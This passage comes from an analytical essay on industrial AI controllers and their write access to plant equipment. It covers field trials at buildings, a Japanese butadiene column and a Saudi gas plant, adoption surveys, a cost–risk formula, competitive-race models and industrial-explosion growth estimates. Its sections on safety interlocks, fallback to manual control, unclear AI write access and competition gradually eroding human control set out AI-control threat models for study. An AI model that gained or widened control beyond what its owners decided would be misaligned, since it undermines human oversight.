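The limits were difficult to write down because building managers, who can recognize a problem when they see it, had never had to list every possible problem in a form a program could use. The final list had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting measurements. Some combinations of limits left the program with no permitted action, so the engineers and managers had to work out which limits were necessary. The program couldn't break the limits on settings, but it sometimes broke the limits on measurements, about as often as Trane's ordinary controls did. The building's own system also checked each command and could change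 it before passing it on.

The measurement was much better than Google's. The AI and Trane's controls ran each building on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each changeover, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. Trane had tuned its own controls before the trials, so the AI may save more in an average building. But the trials took place as the weather changed between warm and cool, and the savings were smaller when the weather was hot or cooling demand was high, because the equipment had little capacity to spare.

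*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these trials as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It also doesn't treat Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because a system that predicts and then picks the best action may be something simpler. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to Google's. The label hardly matters for the question of access, since in both cases a learned system changed equipment settings every five minutes without a person approving each change.

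### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

A chemical plant is a harder test than a cooling system, because a mistake can spoil the product or release something dangerous. The best-documented case is a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when ENEOS bought the business and renamed it ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplied the controller and developed its learning method with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

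The plant separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. It uses a distillation column, a tall vessel in which the substance that boils more easily rises as vapour. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady to maintain the quality of the product. Heat comes partly from waste heat and partly from steam. Steam costs money, so the aim is to use as much waste heat as possible. Two valves control the process, and rain or snow can disturb it quickly.

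Yokogawa (2022) explains why ordinary automation had failed. The standard controller, a relative of the proportional-integral rule on the heated vessel, copes badly with several disturbances at once. The more advanced kind uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the standard controllers' set points, but it handles rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material poorly. So operators moved the two valves by hand. The AI at Yokkaichi took over work people had been doing, whereas in Google's data centres and Trane's buildings it replaced fixed rules in a program.

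The engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the program on it. They checked the resulting controller against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. Then they gave it live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account based on interviews with the plant's staff, adds that operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system by hand before anyone connected the AI to it directly. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and prepared a response in case the AI malfunctioned.

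The AI then ran the two valves for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The project had taken eighteen months. According to Yokogawa, people essentially only had to monitor the AI, and all the product was good enough to ship. The AI set the valve openings directly, whereas Google's and Trane's systems mostly chose targets for other controllers to reach. On the heated vessel, this would be like replacing the controller that moves the oil valve and leaving the alarm and the shutdown unchanged.

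During the trial, several operators phoned to ask if they could stop the AI because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of, one of the plant's staff recalls in Yokogawa's account. They later became comfortable with it. The staff also say they had "no worries at all", because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could stop the AI and return to normal operation, which had always meant moving these two valves by hand.

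After the plant's scheduled maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. In March 2023, ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa announced that the plant would adopt the controller permanently. They reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control (Yokogawa, 2023). The figure compares the steam used to hold the liquid level before and after the change. It covers only that task, so the plant's total energy use will have fallen by less.

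Yokogawa's accounts differ slightly on how the controller handled changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. In the later account, engineers improved the controller with data from the first trial, and the new version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old version would also have worked. Still, operators who change a plant's equipment need to check the old controller, because they can't assume it will still work.

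Using the AI also made staff want it to control more of the plant. At a workshop for younger employees, a team member asked which other areas they would like it to control, and got more answers than he expected. The team hopes to use it next on polymerisation, the later stage that turns butadiene into rubber, though they expect this to be difficult. The staff quoted here appear in a supplier's publicity, so they are unlikely to be the plant's harshest critics. But the owner has kept the controller in routine use, which is stronger evidence than the interviews.

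### Gas processing in Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa has since used the same learning method at a much larger company. In October 2025, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) announced that several of Yokogawa's controllers were running acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant, which belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco. This process washes raw natural gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. Steam then heats the solution to drive out the absorbed gases, so the plant can reuse it. Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous, and the plant must remove it before selling the natural gas.

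Yokogawa took a similar path to the one at Yokkaichi. It trained the controllers on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions still applied. It then brought in the AI in three phases, one part of the process after another, until the AI controlled the core of the unit. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often. These figures are provisional because a detailed evaluation was still under way, and the announcement doesn't give the baseline or the length of the comparison.

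In a celebratory statement, Khalid Al Qahtani, a senior vice president at Aramco, the owner, described the project as one of many at the company and said Aramco would explore further adoption. Within about three and a half years, this kind of controller had gone from running two valves on one column to running the core of a gas-treatment unit. People who expect adoption to be slow can point out that only a handful of sites use these controllers so far, and that engineers had to build a simulator for each new process.

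Although the announcement calls the controllers "agents", they are narrow learned controllers that coordinate with one another.

### What general-purpose agents do in plants

General-purpose AI agents are at an earlier stage. They might do roughly three kinds of work in a control room, which are diagnosing faults, writing control code and changing set points. There is most evidence for the first, less for the second and least for the third.

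Diagnosis needs only permission to read data, and Alhazmi's models did it well on a simulated plant. AI can affect the equipment less visibly through the code it writes. A program drafted by a language model and loaded by an engineer may run in the plant for years, perhaps long after everyone has forgotten who wrote it. A firm could truthfully report that no AI has write access even though an AI wrote much of its control code.

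The clearest documented case of write access to set points is still the air-drying plant in South Korea where Joo and Kim ran their 14 tests. No refinery, power station, cement works or chemical plant is publicly known to have given a general-purpose agent lasting write access of this kind. Some may have done so quietly, since firms have little reason to publish the details of their control systems. Townsend reports that in an isolated laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the lack of public cases.

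The four-step path also fits these agents less well. Yokogawa's engineers could test a controller that operated two valves over most of the conditions it would meet. A general-purpose agent can respond to the same alarm in many more ways, depending on what it reads and which tools it has, so a month without problems alongside the operators tests a much smaller share of what it might do. Its supplier may also replace the underlying model, and the record of good behaviour would then cover only the old one. At Yokkaichi, the staff were building a new version of their controller and planned to go straight back to the current one if the new one didn't work. A plant that rents a language model over the internet may not be able to go back to the previous version.

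A firm could still start by having an agent only recommend changes, log its recommendations for months, and then let it adjust one temperature set point within a range of a few degrees.

### How many sites let AI write to the controls

Individual cases can't show how common access is. Several surveys from 2026 are relevant, but none directly measures how many sites let AI act without a person's approval.

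Schneider Electric, which sells automation equipment, commissioned a poll of 400 energy and chemical executives in 12 countries, covered in Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate*. The executives rated their own organisations at 3.52 on a scale of autonomy and hoped to reach 4.02 by 2030. Schneider Electric's *Global study shows energy industry ramping up investment in autonomous operations* converts these scores to about 70% and 80% autonomy, equivalent to dividing them by five. At the 2030 level, systems would run by themselves in defined situations while people oversee and correct them.

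These scores are weak evidence about AI, because an ordinary controller already runs by itself in defined situations and an executive could reasonably count it as autonomous. Automation Magazine reported that 8% of British organisations in the survey had reached "full autonomy", the lowest share of any country. If that meant plants without operators, there would be dozens of well-known examples by now. The poll is better evidence of executives' desire for more autonomy than of how much they already have.

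A survey in Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing* found that 42% of responding manufacturers used machine learning, 40% used generative and agentic AI, and 18% used physical AI or closed-loop systems. Many manufacturers therefore use general-purpose AI, but the 40% includes any firm that uses a chatbot to summarise reports. The 18% combines robots with closed-loop control, so it doesn't show how many firms let a learned system run a process. Deloitte advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in showing that adoption is broad.

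The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, came closest to answering the question in its 2026 survey on AI threats to operational technology. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. If that share held for the whole 37%, including the pilots, about one organisation in ten would have AI with some form of write access.

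That estimate is rough. Sending data back to a control system can be as harmless as storing a forecast where operators can see it, and a system that can send commands may still need a person to approve each one. The published figures also don't distinguish narrow controllers from general-purpose agents, though from the record so far, most of the systems that send data back are probably narrow. SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) names the sponsor as OPSWAT, which sells security products for industrial networks and benefits if readers worry about such connections.

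For another 26% of the deployments, respondents weren't sure whether their AI could send commands to the equipment. A typical system combines an AI platform, a cloud host and equipment from an automation vendor. Markovic relays the survey report's finding that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. In these plants, somebody may have given the AI access by connecting the three products, without anyone deciding whether the whole system should have it. The sceptics' argument assumes that owners make that decision.

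All of the projects above relied on being able to return to ordinary control, which is also uncertain. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes a separate SANS survey of 696 practitioners, in which 40% didn't know whether their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central computer control. Another 34% thought they could partly do this. Yet every security chief who answered the survey expected the plant to keep running if its office computers were fully compromised, and 62% of them expected to do so by using manual controls for a time.

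Running a whole plant by hand is much harder than switching off one AI system. Google and Trane could return to rules that a computer carried out, without extra staff. Yokkaichi would need operators who know how to balance two valves as the weather changes. Masataka Masutani, who heads production technology at ENEOS Materials, said the retirement of experienced staff was one of the pressures behind the decision to adopt the AI, so the people who could take over the valves are leaving.

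## Why a firm would grant access, and what competitors change

ENEOS Materials had ordinary business reasons for wanting a controller at Yokkaichi: it could save steam, and experienced operators were retiring. An owner in this position has to weigh such gains against the price of the system and the chance that it causes an accident. A firm that cares only about its expected profit grants access if

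b − c > p · s · L

Here b is the yearly gain from granting access and c is the yearly cost of the system. The added yearly chance of a serious accident is p, the total loss from such an accident is L, and the share of that loss the firm bears is s.

Suppose b = $4m, c = $1m, p = 0.002, L = $2bn and s = 0.25. The firm expects to lose 0.002 × 0.25 × $2bn, or $1m a year, against a net gain of $3m, so it adopts. The expected loss to society as a whole is $4m a year for the same $3m gain, so society would be better off if the firm refused. Neighbours, workers and taxpayers bear the rest of the expected loss.

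The company could bear as little as a quarter of an accident's cost even if a court held it fully liable. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so if this one is worth $500m, a $2bn accident bankrupts it and other people bear the remaining $1.5bn.

The highest risk the firm will accept is the net gain divided by its possible loss, which is $3m / $500m, or 0.6% a year. For society the limit is $3m / $2bn, or 0.15%. If the risk is between those two figures, the firm will grant access even though society's expected loss is greater than the gain.

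Now add a competitor. Let m be the profit the firm loses if it holds back and a rival adopts first. The condition becomes

b − c + m > p · s · L

With m = $2 million, the highest risk the firm would accept rises from 0.6% to 1% a year. Society's limit hardly changes, because most of the $2 million goes to the rival instead of being lost.

The firm counts m only if it expects the rival to adopt. If the risk is below 0.6%, it adopts regardless of what the rival does, and if the risk is above 1%, it refuses regardless. Between those levels, its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Suppose two identical firms both face a risk of 0.8%, which costs each of them $4m a year in expected losses. Neither has a reason to adopt if it expects the other to refuse. But if each expects the other to adopt, both do, and each ends up $1m a year worse off than if neither had.

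Nobody can look up p, and the people deciding may not weigh it as the formula does. If p is 0.2% a year, a plant manager who stays for five years has about a 1% chance of being there for the accident, while the savings appear in every annual report. But an accident could also end the manager's career, so the manager has a reason to refuse access even if it would save the firm money on average. If an AI handles disturbances better than the existing controls, as Alhazmi's main model did in simulation, p can be negative, and safety becomes a reason to grant access.

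### Where the gain comes from

The $4m in the example could come from four places. If a plant spends $20m a year on steam and electricity and AI cuts its energy use by 5%, it saves $1m. If the plant sells $300m of product and AI raises the yield by 0.5%, that adds about $1.5m. Avoiding two days of unplanned shutdown, at $500,000 of lost profit a day, adds another $1m. The last $500,000 is saved on overtime and contract staff that a short-handed plant no longer needs.

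The evidence is strongest for energy savings, and comes mainly from Luo and colleagues' alternate-day trials. Those trials were in buildings that made no product, so they can't be used to judge the effect on yield. The labour figure may understate the benefit where staff are scarce. A plant that can't hire anyone who knows how to balance two valves in a rainstorm has to compare the AI with a badly run column rather than with a skilled operator.

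A firm can get some of the gain without granting write access. An AI that predicts when a pump will fail only needs to read data, since a person replaces the pump. If advice alone would prevent the two days of shutdown, write access adds $3m instead of $4m, and the highest risk worth taking for it falls from 0.6% to 0.4%, assuming write access costs the same. But people still have to carry out the advice, and Google's operators asked for direct control to avoid that work.

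The gain may also be slow to arrive. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of American plants' AI use in 2021, conducted with the US Census Bureau and linked to records of output, staff and investment. The survey covered six functions, from production scheduling to sales forecasting, and particular technologies such as machine vision. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase on the study's index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, materials and equipment. For a plant with $300m of sales, that is very roughly $4m a year, as much as the whole gain in the example.

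Plants choose whether to adopt AI, so a simple comparison can mislead. McElheran and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from plants whose adoption depended on whether a lack of AI skills was an obstacle. For those plants the loss was about 44%. They warn that this estimate doesn't apply to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted anyway. The estimates range from 1.33% to 44%, so the direction of the early effect is much better established than its size.

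The records also show some of what went wrong inside the plants. Half-finished goods piled up, and the plants bought more robots and shed workers. In older plants, about half of the lost productivity was associated with dropping management routines that had previously worked, such as regularly reviewing performance figures and tracing problems to their causes. McElheran and colleagues also describe how an algorithm that experiments on a live production line can lose money while it learns, because some of the settings it tries will be worse than the ones it started with.

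The plants and firms that survived this period later did better. Among younger plants, the same one-standard-deviation increase went with roughly 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Firms that used more AI grew their workforce by 0.8% over four years, while manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve. McElheran and colleagues couldn't tell when the gains overtake the losses, because they didn't know what year each plant had adopted AI.

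This changes the role of m, because a rival in the first stretch of the curve is losing money. A firm that holds back may lose nothing for several years and can learn from the rival's mistakes, but it then risks starting its own early losses just as the rival's gains arrive. Large companies can get around this by trying AI at one site. Plants that used no AI but belonged to firms that did had about 40% higher labour productivity, although that figure is the same kind of indirect estimate as the 44%.

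The survey predates ChatGPT and counts forecasting software as AI, so it is evidence about AI in factories generally, but only weak evidence about write access or general-purpose agents. More recent data cover newer systems but are less detailed. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms of all kinds. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Few firms can therefore have lost much profit to a rival's AI so far, but many executives expect that to change. A firm can act on that expectation before any rival has gained anything.

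### How many manufacturers use AI

The same 2021 survey provides the most careful count of American plants using AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI. The most commonly reported barriers were cost and the lack of a suitable use, followed by expertise. For most of these plants, the obstacle was on the left-hand side of the formula. Their managers didn't see a large gain, so they never got as far as weighing it against a frightening accident.

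Newer official figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks. Until November 2025, the survey asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), this wording was meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) reports that the share of manufacturers using AI immediately rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%. That implies a rise from about 4.7% to about 12%, and more than half of those 12% were probably using AI only in the office.

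The 4.7% is far below the 22.8% from four years earlier because the two surveys count different things. The 2021 survey sampled plants, with a disproportionate number of large ones, and gave managers a list of technologies to remind them what they used. The newer one counts firms, most of them tiny. A two-person machine shop and an oil company each count once, so the share of firms is a poor measure of the share of dangerous equipment.

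AI adoption is rising quickly across the economy. Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that 25.0% of all American employers used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, compared with 17.3% a year earlier, though the Census Bureau changed its question again in October. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) used the same survey to calculate a recent average of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. Manufacturing lags behind. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that production was among the functions in which firms were least likely to use AI, while 52% of adopters used it in sales and marketing. Only about a tenth of the businesses they contacted replied.

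In the European Union, 20.0% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Eurostat figures quoted in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026). In the same figures, manufacturing was in the middle of the range across sectors.

Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers, few of which use it in production. Allen cites a household survey in which the use of generative AI at work grew by 14.5 percentage points in manufacturing in the year to November 2025, the fastest growth among the large industries he compared. His figures imply a rise from about 25% of manufacturing workers to about 40%. None of these surveys measures how many people let AI change a set point.

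### Whether competition forces adoption

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that competition will push firms to hand over control even when people can see the danger. As AI systems become able to do more tasks better and more cheaply than employees, firms that refuse to use them will lose out to firms that do, like a clothing company that keeps its manual looms. AIs also make decisions faster than people, so business speeds up until people can't keep up, which gives firms a reason to hand over still more. Eventually AIs are so embedded in systems such as power grids that nobody wants to pay for the ability to switch them off. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because each firm is only responding to the others.

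The comparison with looms depends on how large an advantage AI gives a firm. If energy makes up a tenth of a plant's costs, an AI that saves 10% of the energy lowers total costs by 1%. A rival with loyal customers can absorb that disadvantage for years. In a business that earns three cents on each dollar of sales, the same 1% is about a third of the profit, and the rival will have to respond. The savings from controllers like the one at Yokkaichi are closer to this scale than to the advantage of a power loom. A general-purpose agent that could run a site almost without staff might give a larger advantage, so the pressure on rivals could grow as AI improves. The AI Futures Project's claim that the most aggressive adopters set the pace also requires a large advantage, since otherwise cautious firms can ignore them.

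Competition on speed affects some activities more than others. A trading firm that takes a minute to decide loses to one that takes a second, but a competitor's faster software doesn't change how quickly a distillation column separates butadiene. Purchasing, scheduling and pricing could accelerate in the way Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which would increase the pressure on firms to let an AI direct the site, even if an ordinary controller still operated the valves.

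They cite three disasters as evidence that competition undermines safety. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, designed the Pinto in 25 months and put its petrol tank where it could explode in a rear collision. To compete with Airbus, Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft with new flight-control software and too little testing and pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. At Bhopal in India, a subsidiary of Union Carbide cut maintenance and training as its profits fell, and in 1984 a leak of toxic gas killed thousands.

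These cases show that companies sometimes cut safety under commercial pressure, but not how often, because Hendrycks and colleagues picked cases that ended in disaster. Boeing's is the closest to the question of access, since the company let software act on an aircraft before the pilots properly understood it. Bhopal fits the formula differently. A plant that is losing money has less to lose, which lowers s, so a failing firm may accept a risk that a prosperous competitor would refuse.

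*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, not firms deciding whether to use one. Each of n teams has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety q between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − q wins. The winner's AI works with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

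Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers q by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth q·e to it, so it gains ε·q·e/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has made disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

q = μ / (e · n)

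If the right-hand side is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of q = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams still face a 60% risk. Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk. With two teams and maximum enmity, it rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's.

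In this model the prize alone is enough to start a race, even though each team suffers the disaster as much as anyone does. But the prize is unusual in that only one team can win it. The second butadiene producer to adopt a controller still sells butadiene. A factory also usually can't gain much by skipping precautions if the shutdown system, alarms and set-point limits reduce the savings only slightly. This corresponds to a high μ in the model, and Armstrong and colleagues find that a high enough μ brings the risk close to zero. The model therefore describes AI companies better than their industrial customers. So does an anonymous expert's prediction in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, that market forces will make firms release models even when they privately think serious harm is probable.

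The customers could still cause a harm that doesn't come from any single accident. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) restates an argument that competition may lead people to rely on AI a little more each year until they no longer control the institutions they depend on, even if every system does what its owner intends. For this kind of harm, s is practically zero, because a firm that automates one more plant bears almost none of the harm from society's growing dependence, and no court could work out its share.

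### Courts, insurers, customers and utilities

Narayanan and Kapoor propose to deal with races between companies by making each company bear the cost of its own accidents. In the formula, this means raising s to 1.

| | Highest yearly risk accepted if the rival holds back | Highest yearly risk accepted if the rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm bears a quarter of the loss | 0.6% | 1% |
| Firm bears all of it | 0.15% | 0.25% |

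Full liability removes most of the problem. At the original risk of 0.2%, a firm that pays for all the damage still adopts AI if its rival does, but refuses if its rival refuses. Two careful firms could therefore get stuck with AI that neither would have chosen alone.

It is also hard to hold a firm fully liable. A court can order a firm worth $500m to pay $2bn, but it can't collect the full amount. Liability also comes after the accident. In the Pinto case, a jury found Ford liable when people had already burned to death. If an AI company, a cloud host and an automation vendor each supplied part of the system, the owner may hope to shift some of the blame to them. The threat of liability works best on a large company with a lot to lose and a clear record of who connected what.

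Insurance can turn the risk of a rare catastrophe into a yearly cost. If the firm has to insure the full $2bn, and the insurer knows that write access adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, the premium goes up by at least $4m. That is more than the $3m net gain, so the firm leaves the AI in advisory mode. Voluntary cover may instead make the firm more willing to grant access. Suppose it insures only its own $500m, pays the first $50m of any loss, and pays the same premium whatever its AI is allowed to do. With $3m a year to gain and only $50m to lose, it would accept a risk of up to 6% a year, ten times as much as without insurance.

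So the insurer has to know what the AI can change and how dangerous that is. An inspection can show what the AI can change, though the SANS survey suggests that many owners couldn't say themselves. Learning how dangerous it is from experience may take decades. If a hundred plants ran with AI for five years and had no serious accident, an insurer could be 95% confident only that the risk at each plant was below about 0.6% a year, which is three times the figure in the example. Insurers can improve on this estimate by using near misses and engineering studies. But they also rely on accidents happening independently, and a faulty update to one widely used model could affect a hundred plants in the same week. An insurer that took this seriously would cap its cover or exclude such events, and the uninsured loss would fall on whoever bore it before.

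Customers can punish a careless firm too, if they can tell which firm is careless. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, though they add that Tesla's aggressive approach had so far led to lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, not failure. They give some of the credit for punishing careless firms to regulators, who could revoke a licence. Passengers can also switch quickly to another company's cars. But a tyre maker buying butadiene can't tell from the delivery whether a person or an AI system was operating the valves. It will care if an explosion interrupts supply, so it may ask about reliability, but it has little reason to pay extra for the safety of people who live near its supplier.

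Narayanan and Kapoor accept that customers and workers often can't judge safety, so they recommend inspections, liability, and labels or certificates. They say aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. The Boeing crashes are a warning that even a closely watched industry, where accidents make headlines everywhere, can put competition ahead of safety for a while. Sometimes a whole industry is punished, as when the backlash against nuclear power in many countries held back companies that had done nothing wrong. Firms in such an industry have a reason to police one another, because part of L is a loss they share.

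The claim that competition will force adoption is weakest for utilities. A company that owns the local water pipes or power lines usually has no rival that can take its customers, so m is close to zero. A regulator also often sets the company's prices according to its costs and passes some of any saving on to customers. If the utility in the example could keep only half of the $4m gain, its net gain would be $1m, the same as its expected loss from accidents, so it would have no financial reason to go ahead. But regulators can also make adoption more attractive. Letting the utility recover the cost of an accident through higher bills lowers s, and letting it charge customers for the AI system lowers c.

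Unlike the lines that carry their electricity, power stations often sell into a competitive market. In such a market, a station that burns less fuel can undercut the others, and m applies to it as it does to a chemical plant.

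## Why governments push AI into industry

A regulator helps put AI into industry when it lets a power company charge customers for an AI system. Governments have larger reasons to support industrial AI than the savings at one plant. They care about how much the country can produce and whether its factories could supply an army, and they dislike depending on a rival for anything important.

For a firm, granting access pays if b − c + m > p · s · L. A government has to count all of L, because the people who bear the rest of the loss are its own citizens, and it can mostly ignore m if the rival is another domestic firm. But it can add a benefit that the firm has no way to sell:

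b − c + r > p · L

Here r is the yearly value to the country of making the product at home, for instance because its army will need synthetic rubber in a war. For the plant with a net gain of $3m and an expected loss to society of $4m, the government will want to go ahead only if it thinks r is more than $1m. Nobody can look up r, and a ministry that likes a project can easily convince itself that r is higher than it is.

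Governments can also change the firm's calculation without making the plant any safer. A subsidy lowers c, a cap on liability lowers s, and a faster permit lets the firm get the gain sooner.

### The argument for very fast growth

Some researchers think r could become enormous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains why. Until now, a country that kept building machines eventually ran short of people to work them. If robots could do that work, machines could build both more machines and the robots to work them, and industry could grow many times faster than it ever has. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion.

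Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described three stages of AI-driven industrial growth in a 2025 essay, and Davidson discusses them with his colleague Will MacAskill in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. At first, AI directs human workers in existing factories. Later, robots and automated factories build more of themselves without human labour. Finally, atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble products by guiding individual molecules, makes growth faster still. Nobody has built this technology, and the argument that it is possible rests largely on the fact that living cells do something similar.

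The stage with human workers matters most for the question of access because it could start before anyone has a capable robot. An AI that tells people what to build is directing the site, which is the widest of the five grades of access, and it can do this without write access to any controller.

### How the doubling time is derived

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that industrial output could double roughly every year once robots do the work. He assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and robots for it to operate, but no other new technology. He gives the derivation in his series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

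An economy with a single product shows how the calculation works. Let a be the materials and energy that go into a dollar of output, d the cost of replacing the equipment that wears out, and k the value of the plant needed to make a dollar of output a year. If people consume nothing, everything left over goes into new plant, and output grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − d) / k

Suppose a = 0.50, d = 0.05 and k = 0.75. Each dollar of output leaves 45 cents to invest, and every 75 cents of new plant adds a dollar of yearly output. So g is 0.6 a year, and the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 1.2 years.

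Binder does the same for about 400 products at once:

x − A x − D x = g · K x

Now x lists the output of every industry, and A, D and K are tables of what each industry needs from the others. The solution gives the highest possible growth rate and the mix of products that achieves it. Binder takes the numbers from official American tables for 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and military planners later used it to work out how quickly industry could rearm.

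The calculation counts robot workers as equipment. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works around the clock. If it replaces labour at $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. The computing is harder to price. He assumes that one large server, costing $425,000 including its share of the building, can supply the computing for more than a hundred workers. The number of workers per server depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude.

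He then adds the factors that slow growth. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, and each row also includes the factors from the rows above it.

| Included in the estimate | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
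| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Doubling "roughly every year" therefore applies to an economy that runs its plants day and night and reinvests nearly everything. The cost of robots also matters more than Binder's article suggests. He writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in his own figures it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years for plants run as they are today. That is still far faster than today's economy, which takes decades to double.

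The result isn't peculiar to the United States. Less detailed data for 18 rich countries give an average of 1.3 years after Binder drops two with unreliable figures. Germany is the slowest, at 1.8 years. In reply to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder said he couldn't find reliable data for China but would expect somewhat faster growth there.

### What a head start is worth

If output doubles every year, a country that abstains for five years falls behind its rival by a factor of 32 (2⁵). Adopting the same methods later doesn't close the gap, because both countries then grow at the same rate. Binder gives the example of a two-year head start, which leaves the leader with four times the production. He expects the leader to outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon and to need few soldiers to use them, so even a country with a small population could become a great military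 power.

The factor of 32 falls to 18 if the doubling time is 1.2 years, and to about 5 if it is 2.2 years, the figure that allows for consumption.

It also leaves out the start, when there are hardly any robots. Binder's post on the transition, Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, has the existing economy invest a share f of its output in the robot economy every year. Total output has doubled after

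t = (1/g) · ln(1 + g · k / f)

In the one-product example, with f at 5%, the first doubling takes 3.8 years. After five years, the country's output is about three times its starting level and about three times that of a rival that stood still. In Binder's more detailed model, the first doubling also takes several years. Electricity generation, for example, doubles in about four years and then again in another two.

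A government can raise f substantially, and raising it from 5% to 20% shortens the first doubling from 3.8 years to two. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects governments to divert resources on this scale. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of his views, he thinks they will enter something like a wartime mobilisation once they see how much advanced AI matters.

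The leader might not keep its advantage. Davidson concludes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative, that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could leave the others behind, but only with a concerted effort to stop them copying its technology. By default he expects the technology to spread, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States and competing American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad. For example, American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. A country that had abstained for five years could probably import robots in the same way and avoid repeating the leader's slow start.

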